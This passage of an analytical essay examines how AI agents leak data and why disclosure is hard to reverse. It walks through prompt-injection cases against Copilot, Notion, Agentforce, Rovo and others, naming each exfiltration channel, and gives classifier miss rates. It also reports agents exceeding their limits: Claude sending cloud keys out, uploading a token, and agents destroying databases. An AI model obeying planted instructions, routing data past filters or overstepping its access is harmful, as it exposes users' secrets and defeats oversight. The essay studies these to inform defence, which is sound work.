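The exemption for local reads also depends on the check detecting a bad send. In Shavit's tests it usually could, because most of the malicious calls didn't belong in the plan. An ordinary mistake is harder to catch, because the tool and the recipient may both be the ones the user wanted. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a supplier about a delivery date, and the agent, having opened several files to find the date, might include a rival supplier's prices in the email.

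Only the text of the email is wrong, and the plan can't constrain the text much. Shavit's planner fixes only the details that the request settles and leaves open whatever the agent has to look up. About 61% of the steps in its plans placed no limits on a call's details. A second model reviews the calls that the code flags, but nothing in this call would trigger a flag. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer also isn't shown the tools' output, so it couldn't identify which file the prices came from.

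Google describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent sends private data to the wrong "Mike". A user who sees the address before the email goes out might catch this. The user or the software would need to know where the agent had found the rival's prices to catch those. The agent could still open files without a prompt for each one, as long as the software recorded what the agent took from each file and the check on the email used that record.

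## Cases in which agents leaked data

Security researchers have extracted private data from several assistants and agents that companies use every day, usually without having to break into anything. They put instructions where the software would read them, and the software, which already had access to the company's files, leaked the data. Their reports test premise 2 on real products because they record which channels the data took and whether anyone had a chance to stop it. The reports don't establish how much harm such attacks have done, since a researcher who steals test data from an account he controls proves that a flaw exists without exposing anyone's secrets.

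### The email that nobody opened

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and adds what looks relevant to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with the company's internal material.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security extracted data from Copilot. They sent an email containing planted instructions, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email, picked sensitive material out of its context and wrote that material into the address of an image. When the browser tried to load the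 image, it sent the data to a server the researchers controlled, without the user being asked to approve anything. The same method could have leaked anything else in the context, including earlier chats and any file Copilot had fetched to answer the question.

Microsoft had tried to prevent this by filtering incoming text for planted instructions, removing outside links from Copilot's replies, and letting the browser load images only from approved sites. The email got past the filter because it read like a note to an employee, and the link remover missed some forms of link. The approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data reached the researchers through that service. Earlier versions of the attack required the user to click a link or accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The final version required neither, which is why it is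 called a "zero-click" attack. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a company's administrators would have stopped it.

The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft's entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), it lets an attacker "disclose information over a network". Intruder's page gives two severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. The lower score is based on a high effect on confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability. EchoLeak could therefore reveal a company's secrets without altering a record or interrupting a service, and a permission scheme that checked only for changes would not have flagged it.

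Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, though the literature can give a different impression. The title of Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, describes it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real and widely used, but the only people known to have taken data with EchoLeak are those who discovered it.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once. If an attacker had already used the flaw to steal data, the fix would not have recovered that data. The fix also left in place the weakness that Ravia considers the core of the attack. He calls it a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company could direct the model to the company's internal material.

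### Three more ways out of Copilot

Other researchers soon found that Copilot still leaked data. The Next Web describes two attacks that each needed a single click. One, Reprompt, took data from the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, about five months after learning of it. The other, SearchLeak, worked against the enterprise version despite its additional protections.

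The EchoLeak team, by then part of the network company Cato Networks, returned to the subject in December 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three new zero-click attacks, all of which again began with an email. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out in each:

- Copilot put it in the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched.
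- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with the data, and Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data straight to an outside server, from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access.

Leaks through saved documents are hard to stop with approval prompts. The data left when an automatic process opened the file, possibly after the user had finished with Copilot, so there was no running agent to pause and perhaps no user to ask. A prompt when Copilot saved the document would have come early enough, but the user would have seen only a request to create a file, which sounds harmless.

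Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the saved-document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, so the image flaw stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

Cato also concludes that "too little progress has been made", though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks. Still, a planted email worked against the same product more than a year after EchoLeak, and Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks. Each route also depended on a feature that customers want, so even if Microsoft closes the routes it knows about, every ability it adds to Copilot may open another.

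### Files that left through an approved address

Anthropic restricts which internet addresses Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, can contact. The permitted addresses have to include Anthropic's own, because the product cannot work without it. An outsider showed the company that files could be sent out through that address alone.

In the case Anthropic describes, the folder the user chose contained a malicious file with planted instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox "worked perfectly," Anthropic writes, but the network filter allowed the upload because the destination was an Anthropic address. Anthropic does not mention an approval prompt or any customer whose files were stolen.

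Anthropic then changed the filter to reject requests carrying anyone else's key, which closed the route to strangers' accounts. Unusually for a leak, the stolen copies would have landed on Anthropic's own servers. The company could presumably have deleted them there, but not any copies the attacker had already downloaded.

In January 2026, PromptArmor, the security vendor behind the FrontierBreach benchmark, demonstrated a similar flaw in the email assistant Superhuman AI. As Willison recounts, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and planted instructions in one message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because Superhuman allowed images to load from a Google domain that also hosts those forms.

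A GET request carried the user's emails to the form service of Google, a company almost everyone trusts. The HTTP standard counts GET requests as safe because they are meant only to read data, but the service saved the emails in a stranger's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

### The approval that came too late

In the attacks on Copilot, it leaked data without asking the user anything. Notion AI, the assistant in an app for shared documents, asked the user only after the data had leaked.

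In PromptArmor's demonstration, published in January 2026, a user attaches a candidate's CV and asks Notion AI to update the notes on that candidate in a hiring tracker. The CV contains hidden instructions. Notion AI follows them and adds an image from an outside site to the tracker page, with the tracker's text written into the image's address. Notion then displays a warning where the user can say whether they trust the site.

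PromptArmor confirms that the edit had already taken place when the warning appeared. The warning displayed the address with the tracker's text in it. According to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of the disclosure, the browser requested the image before the user answered, so the data left even if the user understood the warning and rejected the change.

In this case, one action caused both a change and a disclosure, so it shows the difference between them more clearly than the other cases do. The user can restore the tracker by rejecting the edit or deleting the image, but the notes on the candidates will still be in the attacker's server log. A system that graded the edit by how easily someone could undo it on the page would wrongly classify it as fully reversible.

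A few months earlier, in September 2025, researchers had shown that a malicious PDF could make Notion's agents leak data. Notion responded by letting administrators turn off the agents' web access. It also required users to approve suspicious links, and links the model had written, before an agent opened them, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Requiring approval protects data only if the software holds the request back until the user has answered. In January, the software didn't wait, and the user's browser sent the request as it displayed the page.

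takira, in *Notion AI Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration Through Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that Notion closed PromptArmor's report as "Not Applicable". The flaw was still open when PromptArmor published it.

### A public form as the way in

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce agents work on those records. Companies that use Salesforce often put a form on their website where potential customers can leave a name and a message. The software saves each submission as a record, so a stranger can write text that an agent with access to the company's sales data will later read.

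The research group Zenity Labs published an attack of this kind, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker planted instructions through the form. When an agent routinely processed the new record, it looked up other customers' company names and deal sizes and sent them out. The attacker never logged in to Salesforce, and no employee clicked on anything. Zenity noted that the attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

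The data left through DNS lookups, which few people would think of as a way to send messages. DNS is the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. A program has to look up a site's name before it can contact the site, and whoever runs the directory for that domain sees the lookup. An attacker who runs the directory can therefore receive data written into the name, even if no page loads.

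Salesforce had a safeguard that removed untrusted links from its agents' output, but SalesBleed got around it. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* describes an earlier flaw that another security firm, Noma Security, reported in July 2025. By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had patched that flaw so that agents could no longer send output to untrusted addresses.

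Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August by repairing the link safeguard. Concentrating on the outward channel makes sense, because it is the only one of the three conditions on Willison's list that Salesforce can remove without spoiling the product. The form has to accept text from strangers, and a sales agent has to read sales records to be useful. But Salesforce has to find every outward channel, because an attacker can use any one that it missed.

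### A tool that opens web pages

Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across the company's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. It can also open web pages. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates a leak that closely resembles the invented office example.

A user uploads a guide found online, which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires, then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and opens it. The attacker reads them in the site's log. Rovo did not ask for approval at any step, and its page-opening tool had no protection against addresses that the agent had composed itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on web addresses are meant to prevent this.

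Atlassian lets administrators switch off web search for the whole organisation, but this setting removed only Rovo's search tool. Rovo still had the tool for opening results, so some companies may have wrongly thought they had blocked this route. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen the ticket suggestions they had asked for and no sign of the leak.

PromptArmor says it reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It followed up several times over more than two months, heard nothing further, and published while Rovo was still vulnerable. Fixing the page-opening tool alone would not have been enough, because Rovo also displayed images from addresses it had written, which gave attackers a second way to get data out.

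### Login keys sent at the user's own request

Each of the attacks so far relied on a file, email or form that the agent read while doing something else. In February 2026, in a controlled internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tried a simpler approach and persuaded a colleague to give the agent the instructions. The researcher sent an ordinary-looking email asking the colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among its routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's login keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys out 24 times.

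That success rate is far higher than the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for attacks on a benchmark, but the benchmark tests prompt injection, whereas here the instructions came from the user. The 24 out of 25 also comes from a single prompt, so it measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such tricks succeed in general.

The exercise exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument that sending out passwords always goes against the user's wishes, because here the user's own message asked for it. A classifier that infers what the user wants from their messages would have found the request there. Anthropic says that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch in such a case, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. But a contractor might have wondered why a routine setup needed to send login keys to a stranger.

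An approval prompt might not have helped either, since the employee had already agreed to run the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this case, such as blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose and keeping the key file out of the agent's reach. After a real theft, the company could have cancelled the keys, but nobody can make the contents of a hiring tracker secret again once they leak.

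After the exercise, staff posted the prompt in Anthropic's company chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read the chat. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Whether attackers have done this outside research

None of the reports above identifies a victim. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and it can search its own records because it runs Copilot. Cato said it knows of no attack that used ReLeak, but this is a weaker assurance because Cato can only report what it has heard. Poireault does not report any theft through SalesBleed.

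The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that there were none than it would be for most crimes, because these attacks leave few traces. Rovo's chat history looked normal afterwards, and the EchoLeak researchers could stop Copilot from listing the malicious email among its sources. Even a company that searched its logs might find only permitted calls. An owner who would notice a deleted database may have no reason to check whether an attacker copied it through a series of image requests.

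Counts of AI incidents can also be too high. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, Capsule Security discovered flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that were "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)". The entry's text is AI-generated and names no victim. Anyone who counts such entries as thefts is probably counting researchers' demonstrations.

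Criminals use agents to look for secrets. In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software, malicious code on programmers' machines used their own AI assistants to search for them. OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT go after private information, which also suggests that people are trying, but we can't tell from this how many of them are criminals or how often they succeed.

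The published cases don't show how common such theft is. Researchers and security companies choose well-known products, look for the most alarming flaw they can find, and usually give the product's maker time to fix it before they publish. Their results are good evidence that an attacker could have taken the data.

### Leaks without an attacker

Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes a case in which Claude uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to one of the company's computing clusters. Nobody had planted instructions telling it to do this. Anthropic attributes the upload to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

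Whoever holds the token can act as that engineer on GitHub. It stayed inside the company, but other people who used the cluster may have been able to read it. If so, it leaked to people who weren't entitled to it, even though they were colleagues. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone saw it or what the company did afterwards.

Another example, which Anthropic adapted from the same log, more clearly involves an attempt to send data outside. An agent wrote a command to post a script on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing text, so that someone could help debug it. The user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode's classifier is designed to block, so it isn't clear whether the original agent posted the script.

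In both examples the agent used material from the user's own work for a purpose connected with the task, which makes such mistakes hard to recognise. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, including leaks, deletions and other changes, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

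The classifier did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, missing 5.7% of them. A quick filter flags suspicious calls, and a second stage reviews them more carefully. The filter alone missed only 1.8% of the attempts, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls that Anthropic's staff made. Adding the review cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed attempts to 5.7%. Anthropic accepted more leaks in exchange for fewer interruptions, which is probably the right choice for a product that people would otherwise run with no checks. But some of the missed leaks would be permanent, while a wrongly blocked call only has to be retried.

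### The cases side by side

All eight attacks in the table were demonstrations or exercises by researchers. The incidents in the last two rows involved no attacker and come from Anthropic's incident log.

| Case | What the agent could read | How the data left | Was a person asked? | What the fix did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Mail, files, chats | Image request through a Microsoft service | No | Closed the route |
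| ReLeak, 2026 | Mail, files, chats | Image request, link in a saved document, or program | No | Closed all three routes |
| Claude Cowork | Files in the chosen folder | Upload to an approved address | No prompt reported | Blocked other people's keys |
| Superhuman AI, 2026 | The user's mail | Image request to an approved Google domain | No prompt reported | Closed the route |
| Notion AI, 2026 | Hiring tracker | Image request | Yes, but too late | None at publication |
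| Agentforce (SalesBleed), 2026 | Customer and sales records | DNS lookup | No | Repaired the link safeguard |
| Atlassian Rovo | Tickets and documents | Page request | No | None at publication |
| Anthropic's exercise, 2026 | Cloud login keys | Request to an outside address | The employee ran the prompt | Anthropic advises blocking the request and the file |
| GitHub token | An engineer's login token | Upload to an internal cluster | No | Auto mode now checks such actions |
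| Script on Gist | A user's script | Command to post it online | No | Auto mode is designed to block it |

In six of the eight attacks, the data could leave in a request to retrieve something, such as an image, a page or a site's address. This strongly supports premise 2, at least as a claim about what can happen. In the other two, Cowork and Anthropic's exercise, the agent plainly sent something out, and a rule restricting what the agent sent could have caught both without restricting what it read.

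The agents also had permission to read nearly everything they leaked, and in most cases they needed that access for their work. When vendors fixed the leaks, they kept the access and blocked the route through which the data had left. The GitHub token is the only row that certainly involves a real secret rather than a researcher's test data, and no attacker had asked for it.

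## What makes an action reversible, and where disclosure ranks

The attack on Notion AI made an edit that the user could undo and leaked information that nobody could recall, so whether the attack was reversible depends on which effect counts. Premise 3, that nobody can recall disclosed information, sounds like common sense. The larger claim, that disclosure is the *least* reversible action an agent can take, needs a definition of "reversible" precise enough to rank actions.

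### What exact restoration requires

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi hold that someone can restore an earlier state exactly only under three conditions:

- somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the actor can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

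Suppose the office worker's agent deletes a message that nobody outside the company knows about. While the message is in the bin, she can restore it herself. After the bin empties, she has to ask the IT staff, who may be able to recover it from a backup. Without a backup, nobody can recover it. The agent made the same call in all three cases, so a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects are reversible.

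An undo command doesn't guarantee that an action is reversible either. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text typed into a formatted editor.

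Whether an edit or deletion can be reversed depends on the setup, which the owner can improve by keeping fuller copies or testing the undo procedure. But nothing the owner saves can change what an outsider has received.

### The five classes

The paper turns these conditions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
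|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor puts back the recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
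| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act without explicit authority |

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. Changes to access rights, login credentials, the availability of a service or the physical world are all classed as R3.

Sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because deleting it doesn't erase what its readers have learned. A company can lower the class of a file edit to R1 by arranging to save a copy first, but the specification allows no such adjustment for a disclosure.

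The specification makes an exception for changes that send incidental notifications, rating them by how well someone can recover the change itself. When an agent moves a meeting, for example, the calendar notifies everyone invited, and nobody can take that information back. If every such notice counted as disclosure, almost any change to a shared calendar or ticket would be R4. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance, and attacks on real products confirm this. The request that sent Notion's tracker to a stranger was a side effect of an edit, so a reviewer could easily have thought it was incidental.

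A disclosure always fails the condition about outsiders, because disclosing something means an outsider receives it. To that extent, premise 3 is true by definition. That would weaken the argument if the condition were arbitrary, but people who build databases and fault-tolerant computers made much the same distinction decades ago, for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

### Compensation in databases

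A database transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all fail, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions inside a transaction by whether the system must undo them and whether it can. The system need not undo work on a temporary file. It can and must undo an ordinary change to a record if the transaction fails. But it cannot undo what Gray called "real" actions. His examples were operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wing.

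Once a transaction is complete, even ordinary changes cannot be undone in Gray's sense. If a company has underpaid someone, it runs a second transaction that pays the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction, and the practice is much older than computers. Bookkeepers fix a wrong entry by adding a correcting one, never by altering the original. Gray still held this view 25 years later, when he said in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), "You really can't undo the transaction".

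*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) extended compensation to long database jobs that would otherwise hold up other users. It proposed splitting such a job, called a saga, into a series of smaller transactions. The system guarantees that either all the transactions finish or compensating transactions repair the effects of those that did.

The drawback of this arrangement is that other users can see the result of each step before anyone knows whether the whole job will succeed. Suppose a travel agency's system books the last seat on a flight, fails to find a hotel, and cancels the seat. Before the cancellation, another customer sees that the flight is full and buys a ticket elsewhere. The compensation frees the seat but doesn't change what that customer saw or did. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns programmers that compensation must account for work that others did in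 the meantime, but this warning also concerns the state of the records.

Under compensation, an action counts as undone once the records are correct again, even if someone has learned something from it. A step that only read a record leaves nothing to correct, so a saga would treat it as harmless.

### Output that nobody can roll back

In fault-tolerant computing, a program regularly saves its state as a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a crash. If the program sent a message after that checkpoint, it restarts with no record of sending it, although another program has received it. The remedy is to roll the receiver back too, to a point before the message arrived. That may force a third program back, and so on. Engineers call this the domino effect.

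Inside a group of machines under common control, an operator can unsend a message by resetting the machine that received it. This does not work outside the group. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has paid out. Before a system releases any output, it must therefore make sure it will be able to recover the state that produced that output. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

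Their aim was consistency. For example, a bank doesn't want a cash machine to pay out and then lose the record of the payment. The same reasoning applies to secrets, because it depends only on whether anyone can reset the receiver, and nobody can reset a person or someone else's server.

This also explains why a read by itself is easy to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's situation into what it knows, which is the text in its context, and what it has changed in the world. The agent's software can always undo the first by cutting the text back to an earlier point, though logs and saved memories need deleting separately. Information becomes irrecoverable when it passes from something its owner can reset to something the owner can't.

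The researchers do not apply that idea to outsiders, however. They sort actions into four kinds by their effect on the world:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, querying a database or fetching a web page;
- reversible actions, such as creating a file, which have an exact inverse;
- compensable actions, such as sending an email, which a correction can put right;
- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

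Two of these examples conflict with the evidence on leaks. A web fetch can leak data through the URL it requests, as Rovo's did, and an email is compensable here but R4 in *Can You Undo It?*. The two email ratings are compatible, because whether a second email can fix the first depends on what was wrong with it. Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes their mind halfway through a task. A second email solves the problem if the agent sent a supplier the wrong delivery date, but if it sent a rival's prices, a second email only draws attention to them.

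### Counting the options an action closes off

Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, produced a way to measure irreversibility. A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to how far the agent's action moved the world from a baseline. The baseline they favoured is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at that step.

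An obvious way to measure the distance is by whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. In the simplest version, the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y, so it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. The penalty is then 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. A serious defect of this penalty is that any irreversible action incurs the full penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first vase it has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

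Relative reachability corrects this by counting every state that the action has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here S is the set of all states, s_t is the current one and s'_t is the baseline. The formula measures how much less reachable the action has made each state, ignores any gains, and averages the losses. In a test in a small grid world, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. Agents with the relative penalty took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

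Whether this measure would register that somebody has learned a secret depends entirely on what counts as part of the state. An invented example shows how. Suppose an agent can delete a message, and can also tell a rival the price of a planned purchase, which the company has stored elsewhere. If the state records only whether the message exists, there are two possible states. If it also records whether the rival knows the price, there are four. The penalties come out like this:

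| Action | State covers only the message | State also covers the rival's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the message, backup exists | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the message, no backup | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tell the rival the price | 0 | 1/2 |

In the middle column, the leak carries no penalty because it leaves the message untouched. In the right-hand column, the leak makes it impossible to reach either of the states in which the rival doesn't know, which are half of the total. Deleting the only copy of the message makes it impossible to reach the states in which the message exists, so the two actions tie when all states count equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which could give either action the larger penalty.

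A designer could include outsiders' knowledge in the state, but an agent can't observe that knowledge directly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes more generally that an agent's sensors and its representation of the world largely determine which side effects it can observe. In separate work on disclosure, *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) trains agents to hide sensitive parts of the state, using a constraint based on mutual information, a statistical measure of how much an observer can learn about one quantity from another. The constraint limits what an observer can infer but doesn't address whether an earlier state can be restored.

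Relative reachability does handle one kind of leak, the kind that happens after the agent has acted. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at that moment and breaks later, so the method compares how the world would develop from each state if the agent then did nothing further. The document that Copilot saved in one of the ReLeak attacks was a similar case, because it leaked only when other software followed its link. Reading a file usually isn't, since nothing leaks if the agent reads it and stops. Shavit exempts local reads from checks for much the same reason.

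Nobody can compute the measure exactly for anything much more complex than a grid world, so it remains more a way of thinking than a tool.

### When agents deleted data

The case for ranking disclosure as less reversible than deletion depends on backups working. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for the test version and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of television. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air.

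The losses in the Russian-language report fall into more than one of the five classes. One agent made a single mistake, but the part of the database that came back was recoverable and the rest was R4. The television season may be closer to R3. If the raw footage survived, editors could cut the episodes again with more months of work, though probably not into exactly the same programme.

Designers also seem to give recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, found that 27 of the 435 works it covered provided any way to roll back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 papers and public documents about agent systems and found a clear account of recovery in two. Both counts reflect what people chose to publish, and a company may well have good backups that it never mentions. But somebody should test the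 claim that "the agent can only delete things, and we can restore them" before relying on it.

Even so, deletion has an advantage over disclosure that doesn't depend on how careful people are. Reversing a deletion takes only one surviving copy, which someone can open to check that it is the right one. Reversing a disclosure would mean destroying every copy that outsiders hold and erasing their memory of it, and no one could be sure of having found every copy. Extra copies therefore make a deletion easier to reverse and a disclosure harder.

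### Disclosure beside other actions

The table compares disclosure with other things an agent might do by mistake:

| Action | Can someone restore the earlier state? | Can someone make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a full backup | Yes | No need |
| Deleting the only copy | No | Sometimes, by redoing the work |
| Paying the wrong shop by card | No, the payment stays on record | Usually, by a refund or a dispute |
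| Sending cryptocurrency to the wrong person | Only if the recipient returns it | Yes, if someone else covers the loss |
| Sending a message with a wrong date | No | Yes, with a correction |
| Sending a message with a secret | No | Seldom |
| Opening a private folder to everyone | The setting, yes; what people copied, no | Depends on whether anyone looked |
| Causing death or permanent injury | No | No |

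Payments are easier to reverse than disclosures because money is interchangeable. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, puts charging a card in the same class as emailing a customer, on the grounds that both are permanent and immediately visible to other people. The record of a charge does fit that description, but a refund puts the customer almost back where they started. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to undo because there is no bank to handle disputes, so the sender depends on the recipient's goodwill or on a court. Even then, an insurer or an employer could pay the owner the same amount. A leaked secret can't be replaced in this way. A court can award damages for a leaked medical file, but the patient's colleagues still know about the illness.

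Changing an access right is the action most similar to an agent's read. The engineer's blog puts such changes in their own class because the harm comes from what people later do with the access, which nobody can observe at the approval step. If an agent makes a folder of contracts public for an hour, the contracts may not have leaked. The owner can close the folder and check the access log, which, if complete, shows whether anyone opened it. If nobody did, closing the folder restores everything, but if somebody downloaded the contracts, it restores only the access setting.

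Physical injury is the clearest example of a harm that disclosure does not outrank. An agent that controls machinery or a vehicle could kill someone, which cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* puts physical changes in R3 by default, but a permanent injury meets the definition of R4. Disclosure is also in R4, but few people would hesitate to put preventing the injury first.

### Permanence and severity

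An agent that emails next week's canteen menu to a stranger does something irreversible but harmless, while one that takes a large retailer's ordering system offline for two days may cost the retailer millions, even if staff then recover every record. Rating actions by reversibility still puts the menu email in the least reversible class and the outage in a more reversible one.

Waghmare and Sufi deliberately leave severity out of their classes, and warn that an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it. Separating the two is sensible, but it brings back the problem of the hundred vases, because leaking one customer's address and leaking the whole customer database are both R4. A company that used only the classes to decide when to interrupt people would treat both leaks alike. It would also stop the agent before every routine email to a client, even though sending that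 email is often the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. Their formula weighs the penalty against the reward for the task, so the agent breaks the eggs it needs but still avoids breaking the vase.

People can also retain leaked information after it stops doing harm. The price of a planned purchase is very useful to a rival before the deal, but of very little use after the public announcement. A leaked password stops working once its owner cancels it, though the thief still remembers it. A person's medical history or home address may stay sensitive for decades. So two disclosures can be equally permanent but differ greatly in how much harm they do and for how long.

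### The senses in which disclosure comes last

Of the actions an office agent ordinarily takes, disclosure is the one that preparation helps least to reverse. A company can back up files before an agent touches them, route payments through a provider that handles disputes, and log every use of a shared folder. Each step gives the company a chance to repair a mistake. No preparation can make an outsider forget, so precautions against disclosure have to work before the data leaves.

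On the formal measures, disclosure only ties for least reversible. Class R4 contains both disclosure and unrecoverable destruction, and doesn't rank one above the other. *POLAR* (2026), a system that stops agents from making calls whose effects it rates as too hard to reverse, gives each call a score between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse scores highest, a compensable call loses points according to what the compensation fails to recover, and a call that has an external side effect or irreversibly uses something up scores 0. Relative reachability also produced a tie in the example of the message and the price. On these measures, it is therefore defensible to say that no action is less reversible than disclosure, but not that disclosure is less reversible than every other action, since destroying the only copy of something is just as final.

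If the test is whether anyone can make up for the damage, only leaks of lasting, personal or commercially unique information rank as least reversible. An outsider gains almost nothing from a password that its owner has since cancelled, whereas a television company that loses the only copy of its footage can neither restore nor replace it. An agent's software often can't use the name of the tool that opened a file to determine whether the file contains information that would be so damaging to leak.

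## What can be done after a leak

Changing a leaked cloud password takes little effort and compensates for the leak without reversing it. Security staff could therefore answer premise 3 by saying that they seldom need to recall anything. That is a fair answer for passwords, but how far it extends to everything else an agent can read depends on what leaked and whether anyone noticed in time.

### Why nobody can take the information back

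When the police return a stolen laptop, its owner knows that the thief no longer has it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to give back. The file's owner may get a signed promise to delete the copy, but can't check that there are no others.

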